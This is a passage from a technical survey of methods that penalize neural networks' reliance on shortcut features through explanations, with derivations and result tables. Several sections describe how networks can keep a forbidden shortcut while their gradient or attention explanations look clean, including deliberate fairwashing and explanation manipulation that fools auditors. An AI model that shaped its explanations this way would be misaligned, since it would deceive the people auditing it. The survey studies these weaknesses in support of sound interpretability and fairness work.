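Guessing would score about 50%, so the ordinary network had learned little beyond the first two cues. The last row covers only test reviews that contain the pronouns. The pronouns appeared in only about 2% of the training reviews, but they still lowered accuracy considerably on these test reviews.

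CDEP improved accuracy in all three cases, but Rieger and colleagues did not report the same LSTM's accuracy when trained on reviews without planted cues, so it is unclear how much of the lost accuracy CDEP recovered. They also did not compare CDEP with simply deleting the words. Deletion would completely remove "text" and "video" as cues, and these randomly inserted words contribute nothing to a review's sentiment.

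### Beyond BERT-sized classifiers

Recent work with human rationales has mostly used small models. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) trained the attention of four models, with 110 to 160 million parameters, to match rationales on six datasets. BERT got better at recognizing arguments on new topics, but results were inconsistent across tasks and models. They had expected rationales to help most when the marked words alone were enough for a confident prediction, but found no such pattern.

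In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues supervised one of BERT's attention heads, the parallel sets of attention weights within each layer. A score for overlap with the human marks rose from 0.13 to 0.54, and accuracy rose from 69.0% to 69.6%. Yet deleting the words with the most attention reduced the model's confidence slightly less than in ordinary BERT (0.417 compared with 0.447), which fits Ferreira's finding that attention can change without a matching change in what the model uses. The effects on fairness were mixed. The AUC for recognizing abuse aimed at identity groups rose from 0.757 to 0.835, but the AUC for separating toxic from normal posts when both mentioned a group fell from 0.762 to 0.714. *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026) applies the same approach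 to marks based on moral categories such as harm and fairness, again with a standard transformer classifier.

Attention losses have been used on larger models. Kamp and colleagues cite work from 2024 that regularized attention in Llama-2-7b, which has 7 billion parameters. That work aimed to make the model's explanations more faithful, not to remove a known shortcut.

With large language models that generate text, researchers have mainly used attributions for purposes other than input-gradient penalties. *Grad2Reward* (2026) uses one language model to judge another's answer, then uses input × gradient in the judge to divide the reward among the answer's words. The attributions guide training, but they don't penalize the answering model for relying on particular inputs. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), on shortcuts in the safety training of reasoning models, uses input × gradient only as a baseline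 for selecting words. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) suppresses shortcuts by altering gradients with respect to the model's parameters rather than its inputs. It removes the part of each training update that favours the shortcut, so it doesn't need marks on individual words.

In this literature, "rationale" can also mean a written explanation that the model learns to produce. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) finds that including such explanations in training data helps on difficult tasks, but helps less or even distracts the model on simpler ones. This kind of training does not limit which input words the model uses.

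A word-level penalty is hard to extend to generated text in practice because a generative model makes a decision for every word it writes, rather than one per text as a classifier does, and a word that is irrelevant to one decision may be essential to the next. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) suggests concentrating on the words that cause a failure. In its experiments, masking an average of about two input words or word pieces was enough to make a model avoid an error. It proposes using attribution scores to weight words in alignment training, but leaves this for future work.

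## Shortcuts without a fixed location

A mask only works against a shortcut that occupies particular pixels or words. Annotators can't mask a photograph's overall hue or sharpness, or the age of the person in it, without also masking the evidence the model should use. The length of a spoken answer has no location to mask. For shortcuts like these, researchers have applied the penalty to the model's predictions or hidden layers instead of the input.

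### Marking spoken English

*Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (Gao, Gales and Knill, 2026) studies programs that mark spoken answers by people learning English. Human examiners tend to give longer answers higher marks, so a program may learn to reward length, and candidates could then raise their marks by rambling. In an older test of an essay-marking program, the most successful attempt to fool it repeated the same paragraphs 37 times and got the top mark from the program but the bottom mark from a human reader.

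RRR could penalize the effect of length if word count were one of the model's inputs. But these models take a transcript or raw audio, so there is no input value for length to differentiate with respect to. Gao and colleagues penalize the predictions instead. For a batch of answers, let ŷ be the predicted marks, y the examiners' marks and z the lengths, which a separate program computes. Training minimizes

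$$-\rho(\hat{y},y)+\lambda\,\rho(\hat{y},z)$$

where ρ is rank correlation, a measure from −1 to 1 of how similarly two lists rank the same answers. (A smooth approximation to ranking makes the loss differentiable.)

| Marker without the penalty | Measure of length | Predicted marks and length | Examiners' marks and length | Predicted and examiners' marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Word count | 0.872 | 0.659 | 0.758 |
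| Audio | Speaking time | 0.705 | 0.450 | 0.612 |

A λ of about 0.13 for text and 0.17 for audio lowered the correlation with length to the examiners' level, but moderately reduced the audio marker's accuracy. Larger values reduced accuracy more sharply. Some correlation should remain, because length is related to ability.

Gao and colleagues treat a higher correlation with length than the examiners' as the sign of a shortcut. That test is too strict. Examiners' marks also vary for reasons that a transcript doesn't contain, and a good prediction leaves that variation out. If ŷ is the best possible prediction from the transcript by squared error, then for ordinary correlation

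$$\text{corr}(\hat{y},z)=\frac{\text{corr}(y,z)}{\text{corr}(\hat{y},y)}$$

For the text marker, this gives 0.659/0.758, or 0.87, almost exactly the 0.872 they observed, though the comparison is approximate because they used rank correlation. An ideal marker with the same accuracy would therefore also have failed their test.

A comparison with Qwen2.5-72B gives better evidence that the text marker relied on length more than it needed to. This general language model, which had no training on these marks, agreed with the examiners about as well as the text marker did (0.755), but its marks correlated less with word count (0.733). The most direct test would be to pad answers with repetition and see whether their marks rise, but Gao and colleagues do not report such a test.

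### A direction in place of a mask

A penalty inside the network can act on a concept that has no input value of its own. Let a(x) be the vector of activations of a hidden layer, and let f̃ be the rest of the network, which turns them into an output. A concept such as brightness often corresponds roughly to a direction h in activation space, so brightening an image moves its activations along h.

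RRR already penalizes directions, though only very simple ones. If e_d is a vector with a 1 at pixel d and 0 everywhere else, then for an output f

$$\lVert A\odot\nabla_x f\rVert^2=\sum_{d:\,A_d=1}\big(\nabla_x f\cdot e_d\big)^2$$

Each term is the output's squared sensitivity to moving the input in one direction, the one that changes a single pixel. *From Hope to Safety* introduces a method called RR-ClArC, which replaces all these terms with one direction in the hidden layer:

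$$\big(\nabla_a\tilde f(a(x))\cdot h\big)^2$$

Finding h requires only a yes-or-no label for whether each image contains the concept. RR-ClArC then freezes every layer up to the one where h was measured, since h might otherwise stop representing the concept. The gradient only has to be computed back to that layer, so RR-ClArC lengthened the training of a VGG-16 network by about 20%, compared with 73% for RRR.

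### Finding the right direction

Training a linear classifier to separate activations with and without the concept, then using its weights as h, can give the wrong direction. Suppose the layer has two units, where a₁ is the concept plus some noise and a₂ is the same noise alone. The best classifier computes a₁ − a₂ to cancel the noise, so its weights are (1, −1). But adding the concept changes only a₁, so the true direction is (1, 0). If the network's output is a₁ + a₂, its derivative along (1, −1) is zero and so is the penalty, even though the output still rises by one unit for each unit of the concept.

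*From Hope to Safety* instead uses the covariance between each unit's activation and the concept label. With yes-or-no labels, this is proportional to the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, which gives (1, 0) in the example. When the researchers added the concept themselves and measured the change in activations, the covariance direction had a cosine similarity of over 0.9 with the average change in VGG-16. Directions from linear classifiers scored below 0.6.

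They tested the penalty on four shortcuts and three network architectures. They planted three: extra brightness in hand X-rays used to estimate a child's age, a message hidden in the lowest bits of skin-lesion images, and a timestamp on ImageNet photographs. The fourth was already in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which people with visible collars are less often blond. The table gives VGG-16's accuracy on test images that contain the shortcut.

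| Training | Bone age, brightness | Skin lesions, hidden message | ImageNet, timestamp | Hair colour, collar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49.8% | 34.9% | 43.5% | 82.8% |
| RRR | 49.8% | 42.8% | 49.6% | 91.2% |
| Direction deleted | 77.4% | 49.0% | 62.6% | 60.8% |
| Direction penalized (RR-ClArC) | 77.7% | 57.0% | 62.6% | 92.6% |

RRR did little against the brightness and hidden-message shortcuts because its mask had to cover the whole image, so it penalized gradients equally at every pixel. On the collar shortcut, which can be masked, RR-ClArC's lead over RRR is smaller than the standard error. The case for penalizing a direction, as RR-ClArC does, therefore depends mostly on planted shortcuts.

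On clean images, VGG-16 trained with the penalty scored within two points of the same model trained ordinarily, but the other architectures lost up to 5.5 points. Tuning λ may also take a lot of work, since the best value ranged from 10⁸ to 5 × 10¹¹ in the settings with published values.

### Deleting a direction or penalizing it

The "direction deleted" row needs no penalty. At test time, a program shifts each image's activations along h until their component in that direction equals the average for clean images. With a linear output f = w·a and an h of length 1, this has the same effect, apart from a constant, as replacing the weights w with

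$$w-(w\cdot h)\,h$$

The output can no longer respond to that component, however large it is. A penalty only shrinks w·h, and the prediction loss retrains the other weights at the same time, so the network can learn to compensate.

Deletion gives the later layers no chance to adapt. It cut the accuracy of an EfficientNet-B0 network on clean skin-lesion images from 84.2% to 19.7%. Deletion also affects every class. The timestamp was a shortcut for "tench", a kind of fish, but similar features help a network recognize digital clocks. Penalizing only the tench output preserved VGG-16's accuracy on clocks and related classes, while deletion lowered it.

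### When every example has the shortcut

*From Hope to Safety* estimates h from images of a single class, some with the shortcut and some without. This is impossible if every example of the class has the shortcut, as in ColorMNIST, where every zero is red. In *Concept Distillation*, Gupta, Saini and Narayanan (2023) therefore used separate example images, such as plain colour patches. They found that a network trained on red zeros confused red with red zeros. To avoid this, they took the direction from DINO, a model pretrained on a large and varied image collection, and translated it into the smaller network's activations.

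This helped considerably when the training digits were filled with a texture that revealed their class. Accuracy on randomly textured test digits was 11.2% with ordinary training, 11.4% with RRR, 38.7% with a direction from the biased network and 48.8% with one from DINO. The gain was small on a more realistic task. A network trained to recognize gender from photographs of young women and old men scored 56.9% on old women and young men, and the penalty raised this to 63.0%, where guessing gives 50%.

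Unlike RR-ClArC's loss, the loss in *Concept Distillation* can fall without making the network less sensitive to the concept. It penalizes the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the concept direction, so the size of the gradient doesn't matter. If the gradient has a component of 2 along the concept direction and 0 perpendicular to it, the cosine is 1. Raising the perpendicular component to 10 reduces the cosine to about 0.2, but the network is still just as sensitive to the concept.

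### Feedback in symbols

Another solution is to make the concept an explicit input. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) splits the classifier into two networks. The first converts an image into a table with a row for each object and columns for attributes such as shape, size and colour, and the second classifies the image from the table. A user who sees that the colour grey influenced a decision can forbid it everywhere with one rule, implemented as an ordinary RRR-style mask over the "grey" column.

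One experiment used computer-generated scenes in three classes. Scenes in one class contain a large cube and a large cylinder, and the cube is always grey in training but has a random colour in testing. Training an ordinary image network to focus its explanations on the outlined relevant objects raised test accuracy only from 70.3% to 70.8%. An outline can direct the network to the cube but can't indicate that it should ignore the cube's colour.

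With the table, the rule against grey raised accuracy on the affected class from 53.0% to 83.5%. Balanced accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%, so average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to about 83%. Giving the network the complete rule for each class worked better, at 91.3%, but someone who can write those rules has little need to train a classifier.

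The method also depends on an accurate table. Stammer and colleagues pretrained the first network on labelled scenes of the same kind, but most real photographs have no such labels.

### SITAR: using correlation to choose what to penalize

Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, try to do without human labels for the concepts. Their method, SITAR, uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers z and reconstructs the image from them. They train it to be *disentangled*, meaning that each number should control one property of the image, such as colour. SITAR then scores each number by its absolute correlation v_j with the class label, and adds random noise in proportion to that score:

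$$\bar z_j=z_j+\alpha\,v_j\,e_j,\qquad e_j\sim N(0,1)$$

The classifier has to predict the label from the noisy list and give nearly the same output as it does without noise. For small α, the expected squared change in its output is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(\bar z)-f(z)\rVert^2\approx\alpha^2\sum_j v_j^2\left\lVert\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j}\right\rVert^2$$

This is a gradient penalty with a soft mask, in which squared correlation replaces human judgement.

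It therefore assumes that shortcut features correlate with the label more strongly than core features do. Pal and colleagues' main demonstration satisfies this assumption by design. In their two-class version of ColorMNIST, the digit's shape indicates the training label 75% of the time and its colour 90% of the time, which gives correlations of 0.5 and 0.8. A feature encoding colour as a single number would therefore receive a penalty weight of 0.64, and one encoding shape only 0.25. If the labels had no errors, shape would have a correlation of 1, and the penalty would be heavier on shape, the core feature, than on colour.

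Many real datasets are more like the second case. In Waterbirds, the bird determines the label, while the background matches the label in only most images. SITAR can still work if the autoencoder needs many numbers to describe a bird, each weakly correlated with the label, but only a few to describe the shortcut. So v_j partly measures how compactly the autoencoder stores a feature, and SITAR could penalize a core feature that is simple to describe.

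The results fit this account. Pal and colleagues removed every training image that contradicted the shortcut and trained directly on the pixels. On CelebA, where the task was to recognize blond hair and gender was the shortcut, worst-group accuracy rose from 27.5% to 58.9%, and a single number mostly controlled apparent gender. On Waterbirds, where the backgrounds are complex, it rose only from 23.9% to 31.0%. With features from a pretrained network and the usual training images, SITAR reached 87.3% on Waterbirds, but a simpler method that retrains with extra weight on misclassified examples reached 86.7%. The experiments with pretrained features also selected models by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires knowing the groups.

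When colour carried no information in ColorMNIST, SITAR scored 68.8%, compared with 74.4% for ordinary training. There was no shortcut for the noise to suppress, so it could only weaken the evidence.

SITAR's other assumption, disentanglement, is hardest to satisfy when there is a shortcut, because a shortcut feature and a core feature are correlated in the training data almost by definition. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, trained 4,260 models, mostly on images where two properties were correlated, and found that standard methods tended to mix the two. They also proved that, under certain conditions, an autoencoder that treats its latent variables as independent cannot both match correlated data perfectly and keep the properties separate.

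The autoencoder might store a shortcut s and a core feature c as their sum, s + c, and their difference, c − s. If s and c are both positively correlated with the label, the sum has the higher correlation and gets most of the penalty. A classifier that switches to the difference is still as sensitive to the shortcut as to the core feature, but with the opposite sign. Träuble and colleagues found that a few labels for the properties could separate them, but SITAR was designed to avoid needing such labels.

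### Which layer to constrain

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) found in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* that networks do not store each shortcut in one known layer, which makes it harder to choose a single hidden layer to penalize. They divided each of four kinds of image network into six blocks of layers, then trained some blocks on data with a shortcut and others on matching data without it. They compared errors on clean test images to measure how much of the shortcut's damage came from each part.

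Shortcut learning was spread across several blocks. Earlier blocks mostly encoded the shortcut, and most of the *forgetting*, meaning the loss of the use of core features, happened in the last block. Where encoding happened varied with the shortcut. In a small vision transformer, about 80% of the encoding of a watermark took place in the second and third blocks, while 59% of the encoding of gender in CelebA took place in the fifth.

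This gives some support to *From Hope to Safety*'s choice of the last convolutional layer. A direction from an early layer could miss a concept like gender, which later layers build from many simpler features. The last block also accounted for 67% to 88% of the forgetting in fine-tuned networks with a strong shortcut, so the earlier layers usually still contained most of the core information that retraining would need. But Tsoy and Konstantinov recovered this information with clean data, whereas training with a penalty has to recover it from data in which the shortcut still works.

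## How reliance can survive a small gradient

In a linear model, a feature's gradient is the same for every input, so once training has pushed it to zero, the model no longer uses that feature.

A neural network's gradient can differ from one input to the next. The effect on the output f of changing a feature from a to b then depends on the gradients at all the values in between:

$$f(b)-f(a)=\int_a^b f'(x)\,dx$$

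RRR penalizes the gradient only at the training examples, so a network can keep the penalty low by being flat at those points and steep between them.

### A steep step between two flat points

The following example is an invention for illustration and doesn't come from a published paper. Suppose a shortcut feature x takes only the values −1 and 1, which stand for two hospitals. The network adds 3 tanh(10x) to its logit for disease, where tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The gradient of this term is

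$$\frac{30}{\cosh^2(10x)}$$

The gradient is about 0.00000025 at both x = −1 and x = 1, but switching the hospital moves the logit by 6. If the other evidence is evenly balanced, that changes the predicted probability of disease from 5% to 95%. The gradient reaches 30 at x = 0, where there are no training examples.

The term 3x would give practically the same predictions as the step on every training example, but its gradient is 3. The two therefore fit the labels about equally well, and the penalty favours the step. Dropping x altogether would also bring the penalty to zero, but it would raise the prediction loss if the hospital helps predict the training labels.

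The step doesn't have to be as steep as this. The table gives the results for 3 tanh(ax) with smaller values of a.

| a | Gradient at −1 and 1 | Change in the logit between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.18 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 6.0 |

The gradient at the two data points is largest when a is about 0.77. Below that value, training can reduce the penalty by shrinking a, which weakens the reliance. Above it, training can reduce the penalty by increasing a, which sharpens the step and leaves the reliance intact. The outcome may therefore depend on how strongly the network already uses the feature when the penalty takes effect.

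In *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues deliberately produced a similar effect in real networks. They took networks already trained on tables about people, such as credit applicants and defendants, and trained them further with a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to one sensitive column, such as gender. That gradient became small, even on new examples. But the networks were more accurate than networks trained with the column held constant, which suggests that they still used it.

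This case is less clear-cut than the tanh example. Five other attribution methods also gave the column lower scores, including LIME and integrated gradients, which do not depend only on the slope at the data point. The model may therefore really rely less on the column.

### Which shortcuts and networks are at risk

A gradient penalty can most easily miss a step when a feature has a few widely separated values, because no training example falls on the steep part. Yes-or-no columns and words are both features of this kind. "Gay" and "straight" each have one fixed embedding, and most points between them correspond to no word. A network's output can be flat around both embeddings and still differ greatly between the two words. Coloured patches in photographs are less risky because they vary in shade and size, which puts training examples in some of the gaps.

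The squares in Decoy MNIST also take separated values, because they come in only ten shades, but neighbouring shades are only about 0.1 apart on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. To move a logit by 3 between two neighbouring shades, the network needs a slope of more than 30 somewhere in the gap, and it must be flat again at the next shade. The same change between −1 and 1 needs a slope of only 1.5. A small network that starts with small weights is unlikely to learn such steep steps, and weight decay makes this even less likely. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* describes a toy experiment in which a network had almost no gradient for the forbidden feature at the training points, but its decision boundary still bent with that feature until strong weight decay straightened it.

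ReLU networks can build a perfectly flat step from two units:

$$6\big[\text{ReLU}(x+\tfrac12)-\text{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)\big]-3$$

This equals −3 at x = −1 and 3 at x = 1, and its gradient at both points is zero. However, the penalty does little to help training find this solution. Shifting the point where a ReLU unit switches on doesn't change the logit's gradient at a training example until that point passes the example, so the penalty provides no gradual signal for moving it. This may be another reason small ReLU networks often drop the shortcut instead of hiding it.

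### Confident outputs

The gradient of the predicted probability, the true class's log probability or the loss shrinks as the network becomes more confident. This is another weakness of penalties and audits that use these gradients, and RRR avoids it.

Suppose the true class leads the other class by 3 logits, and the shortcut has a weight of 2 in that lead. The gradient of the true class's log probability with respect to the shortcut is then 0.095. If training triples all the weights in the last layer, the lead becomes 9, the shortcut's weight becomes 6 and the gradient falls to 0.0007. The network still predicts the same classes and gives the shortcut the same importance relative to the other evidence, but the squared penalty is about 16,000 times smaller.

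### The same information in other features

Even in a linear model, a zero gradient for one column rules out reliance on that column only. The weight can move to another column with the same information, as in the earlier example of two identical features. If a lender penalizes its model for using gender, the model could use titles such as Mr and Ms instead.

Redundant columns can also make a feature look unimportant without changing its gradient. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, consider a lender whose model gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. They add a column for taxes, which are always 40% of income, and then add this to the model:

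$$1000\,(0.4\,x_{\text{income}}-x_{\text{taxes}})$$

The extra term is zero for every applicant, so the predictions stay the same. But the weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, so in a chart of relative importance, only the applicant's finances would seem to matter. An RRR penalty on gender would still apply in full because it depends on the size of gender's gradient, whereas a penalty on gender's share of the explanation would almost vanish.

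Information can also move between parts of a network. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, penalized attention to gendered pronouns in a task where the pronouns determined the label. In their simplest model, attention to the pronouns fell from 99.2% to 0.8%, but accuracy fell only from 100% to 99.2%. The same kind of model reached 66.8% without pronouns, so the penalized model must still have been using them.

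That model does not mix words before applying attention, so the information can't have moved to neighbouring words. Pruthi and colleagues found that such models tend to enlarge the vectors of the forbidden words, which offsets the small attention weights. In recurrent networks, which read a text in order, the vectors of neighbouring words can absorb the information. But the penalty did not always fail. When they added an irrelevant sentence to each film review and penalized attention to the review, the strongest penalty reduced the simplest model's accuracy from 70.7% to 48.4%, about the level of guessing.

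An input-gradient penalty is harder to evade in this way than an attention penalty or RRR-G, because the input gradient accounts for every path from the masked word or pixel to the output.

### When explanations disagree about the same network

Friedrich and colleagues checked their corrected networks with three kinds of explanation. Their "wrong reason" (WR) score is the percentage of pixels in the shortcut region that are active in an explanation. They set negative attributions to zero, rescale each map to 0–1, and count a pixel as active if its value exceeds a threshold, such as the average over all the test maps. The table gives the scores for the grey squares in Decoy MNIST.

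| Training | Input gradient | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.1% | 38.7% | 59.8% |
| RRR | 0.0% | 13.3% | 32.1% |
| RRR-G | 11.9% | 1.5% | 33.3% |
| Extra training images | 7.3% | 14.7% | 36.9% |
| HINT | 11.9% | 46.8% | 53.8% |

(The paper abbreviates input gradients as "IG", which elsewhere usually means integrated gradients. A reader who confuses the two would think that RRR had passed a much harder test, since integrated gradients can detect a step that the gradient at one point misses.)

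RRR and RRR-G each had the lowest score on the explanation it penalized. RRR also lowered the other two scores considerably, so it did more than change the gradients. This leaves the question of what the remaining 13.3% and 32.1% mean.

The network may still have relied on the squares to some extent. LIME makes large changes to the image, so it could reveal a step between shades that the gradient does not. But the shades in the test images were misleading, and the network classified those images as accurately as one trained without squares. Any remaining reliance must therefore have been too weak to change many answers, though it could still have affected the network's confidence.

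Grad-CAM and LIME may instead have been wrong, and several results support this. Adding corrected training images does not optimize any explanation, so it creates no pressure to make one misleading. It restored accuracy as well as RRR did, yet left slightly higher Grad-CAM and LIME scores. HINT raised the Grad-CAM score while improving accuracy by almost 18 points. Friedrich and colleagues also show a case where the network clearly used the square but the Grad-CAM map missed it.

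Faulty explanations therefore probably account for most of the remaining scores on Decoy MNIST. Scores for a network trained without squares would help to settle this by showing how often each method marks a square the network never learned to use, but Friedrich and colleagues do not report them.

The skin-lesion results are more worrying because accuracy isn't as reassuring there. RRR halved the gradient score for the coloured patches, from 33.2% to 16.6%, but LIME's score fell only from 63.6% to 58.9%, and accuracy on patch-free images did not improve. With CDEP, the Grad-CAM score fell from 35.2% to 5.4% while LIME's rose to 67.4%. Friedrich and colleagues treat the lower scores as evidence that the methods work. They may be right, but one would also expect these scores if the explanations had changed while the networks kept using the patches.

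### Changing explanations on purpose

Other researchers have deliberately changed explanations while keeping predictions the same, mostly to find out whether an auditor could trust the explanations.

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tuned three large image classifiers with a penalty on their attribution maps. One version of the penalty lowered the attribution of the pixels that had originally mattered most. This is an ordinary explanation penalty with a mask over those pixels, much like a round of find-another-explanation. Across all versions, ImageNet accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points, and the maps changed on new images too.

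They then altered pixels in order of importance to test which ones the fine-tuned network used. Altering them in the order given by the original map weakened the predictions of the original and fine-tuned networks almost equally. Using the new map's order weakened them less than altering pixels at random. Fine-tuning had therefore changed the explanation map, but the network still relied on the same pixels.

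Anders and colleagues prove more generally that for any classifier, there is another that gives identical outputs on all realistic data but has almost any gradient explanation one likes. This is possible because realistic images fill only a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel combinations. The data determine how the output changes from one realistic image to another, but not in the far more numerous directions that lead away from realistic images. In experiments on three image datasets, they trained networks whose explanations looked like the number 42, while accuracy changed by only about 0.2%.

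This also explains why the tanh example works. The hospital feature is always −1 or 1 in the data, so a small move away from either value gives an input that never occurs, and the data don't constrain the slope there. If the feature varied continuously, the data would constrain the slope.

Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, attached a second network to a text classifier based on BERT. The second network had large gradients for a chosen word but gave every class about the same score, so it dominated the explanation and hardly affected the answer. The combined sentiment classifier made the same prediction as the original 99% of the time, but its gradients ranked the first word as the most important in 99.5% of sentences, up from 8.3%. With integrated gradients, that share rose only from 2.2% to 2.8%.

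Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, kept the model fixed and changed the image. Barely visible changes made the explanation for a picture of a dog look like the explanation for a picture of a cat, while the model's output stayed almost the same. They attribute this to sharp bends in the function the network computes, and smoothing those bends made explanations more stable. An explanation penalty that makes the gradient small on one training image therefore does not guarantee a small gradient on another image that looks identical to a person.

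### What this implies for honest training

These results prove that misleading models exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. Training with RRR doesn't involve attaching a second network to the model or optimizing for an explanation in the shape of a 42. It may also be easier for a network trained from scratch to drop a shortcut than to learn a steep step around it, as the results on Decoy MNIST suggest.

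However, some of the deliberate manipulations used almost the same loss as an honest correction. Dimanov and colleagues penalized the gradient of an unwanted feature, as RRR does. Minimizing the prediction loss favors keeping a useful shortcut, whatever the developer intended. Pruthi and colleagues stopped training where attention to the forbidden words was lowest, provided that accuracy was within 2% of the original. A developer who selects for a low penalty and high accuracy on data that still contains the shortcut uses nearly the same criterion, and could easily choose a model that still relies on the shortcut despite the low penalty.

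Wang and colleagues also report a result with no misleading target. Before attaching the second network, they fine-tuned some classifiers to reduce the attribution of *every* word. In the combined sentiment model, the share of attribution on words other than the first fell from about 32% to 9%, but accuracy was still 92.4%, against the original classifier's 92.7%. A classifier can't be right that often without using the text, so the smaller gradients can't have meant that it had stopped doing so. The penalty used the gradient of the loss, so the classifier could have reduced the penalty just by becoming more confident.

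The best evidence from training with no intent to deceive comes from Ferreira and colleagues, who guided a text classifier's last-layer attention towards human annotations and more than doubled its agreement with them. In the layer below, agreement rose only from 37 to 45 on a 100-point scale, and it hardly changed in the earlier layers they report. They describe this as "hacking" the explanation loss. Attributions covering the whole network were much harder to hack, which is a point in favour of input gradients, but matching those attributions closely reduced accuracy.

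## Extending the constraint beyond the training points

A network that is flat at its training examples can still be steep between them, so two closely related papers constrain it throughout a region around each example. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* alters the masked features during training and requires the network to keep giving the right answer. R4, the stricter penalty from Ghitu and colleagues, requires the masked gradient to stay small as the masked features change.

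### Why a gradient penalty needs a smooth model

Heo and colleagues analyse RRR with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Its *length scale* θ is the distance over which a function's values tend to stay similar, so a long length scale means a smooth function. They consider a regression problem with one core feature and one shortcut feature, and assume RRR has made the derivative with respect to the shortcut zero at every training example. According to their theorem, moving the shortcut away from its training value still changes the prediction, by an amount proportional to the expected value of 1/θ². The penalty therefore works away from the training examples only if the function is very smooth.

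A case with one training example shows why. Suppose its label is 1, its shortcut value is 0 and the gradient there is 0. With the core feature held fixed, the average prediction of the Gaussian process is

$$f(x)=e^{-x^2/2\theta^2}$$

At x = 1, the prediction has fallen by 0.39 if θ = 1, but only by 0.005 if θ = 10. The gradient at the training example is zero in both cases.

The theorem is more useful as an intuition than as a bound. The proof averages over length scales but treats as fixed some coefficients that depend on them. The lower bound also can't be positive for every dataset, because if all the labels are zero, the average prediction is zero everywhere.

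Weight decay also smooths the network's response to core features, but that response may need to be sharp. A Gaussian process can have a long length scale for the shortcut alone, but Heo and colleagues point out that neural networks have no such separate setting. In their two-dimensional experiment, RRR needed strong weight decay to straighten the decision boundary, while a network trained on a whole range of shortcut values learned an almost straight boundary without weight decay.

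Another of their theorems gives an upper bound for training on altered inputs. An input is "covered" if the network's loss there is low, and the bound shrinks as the largest gap between covered inputs shrinks. Good coverage can therefore replace smoothing. But nobody can measure that gap for real images, so the theorem can't be used to certify any particular network.

### Training on altered masks

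Heo and colleagues add a second prediction loss to the usual one. If A_n is the mask for example n, training minimizes

$$\sum_n\Big[\ell\big(f(x_n),y_n\big)+\alpha\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty\le\kappa}\ell\big(f(x_n+\epsilon\odot A_n),y_n\big)\Big]$$

The new term is the loss on the worst version of the example that results from changing each masked feature by at most κ. Finding the exact worst version is impractical, so they try three approximations:

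- *Random perturbations* add Gaussian noise to the masked features and average the loss over several noisy copies.
- *Adversarial perturbations* come from a search that takes seven steps, each in a direction that raises the loss, without leaving the allowed range.
- *Interval bounds* replace each masked feature with a range of values and compute the range that every unit in the network could then produce. The loss combines the lowest possible logit for the true class with the highest possible logits for the others.

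The two-unit ReLU step from the previous section, which is flat at x = −1 and x = 1, shows how the last two differ. An adversarial search that starts at x = −1 has no slope to follow and never moves, although starting from a random nearby point could fix this. With κ = 2, x can be anywhere from −3 to 1, so the interval calculation gives

$$6\big([0,1.5]-[0,0.5]\big)-3=[-6,6]$$

This detects the step but exaggerates it, because the calculation treats the two units as independent when both depend on the same x. The true range is −3 to 3. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer. Heo and colleagues recommend interval bounds only for networks with fewer than four layers, although the network they used for skin lesions had seven.

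### Why random noise fails on a large mask

Random noise is the easiest method to implement, but Heo and colleagues show that it becomes ineffective as the number of masked features grows. Suppose D masked features each equal the target y exactly, while one core feature equals y plus noise of variance 1/K. Training adds independent noise of variance 1 to every masked feature. A linear model can average the masked features, and the noise in that average has a variance of only 1/D. The best model weights the two sources of information by the inverse of their variances, so the core feature's weight is

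$$w_{\text{core}}=\frac{K}{K+D}$$

With K = 10 and D = 392 (half the pixels of an MNIST image), this is 10/402, or 0.025. Each masked pixel has a weight of 0.0025, which would be easy to overlook in a gradient map, but together the masked pixels account for 97.5% of the total weight.

The derivation uses only the noisy inputs, but the actual loss also includes the original examples, where the masked features are perfect predictors. If the two parts of the loss count equally, the core feature's weight falls to K/(K + 2D), or 0.013. Adding more noise raises the weight slowly. In the calculation with only noisy inputs, a weight of 0.9 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 19.

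The noise cancels because it is independent from pixel to pixel. If training instead shifted all the masked features by the same random amount, averaging could not remove the noise, and the core feature's weight would be K/(K + 1), or 0.91, for any D. But in real images, a network could respond to contrasts within the masked region, because a uniform shift doesn't change them.

### Results for perturbation training

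The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs, and training time on ISIC as a multiple of ordinary training time. The Decoy MNIST results use the harder version from Heo and colleagues, in which the decoy fills half the image.

| Training | Decoy MNIST | Sugar beet | ISIC | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% | 1× |
| RRR | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% | 2.3× |
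| CDEP | 10.0% | 54.2% | 60.9% | – |
| Random perturbations | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% | – |
| Adversarial perturbations | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% | 4.9× |
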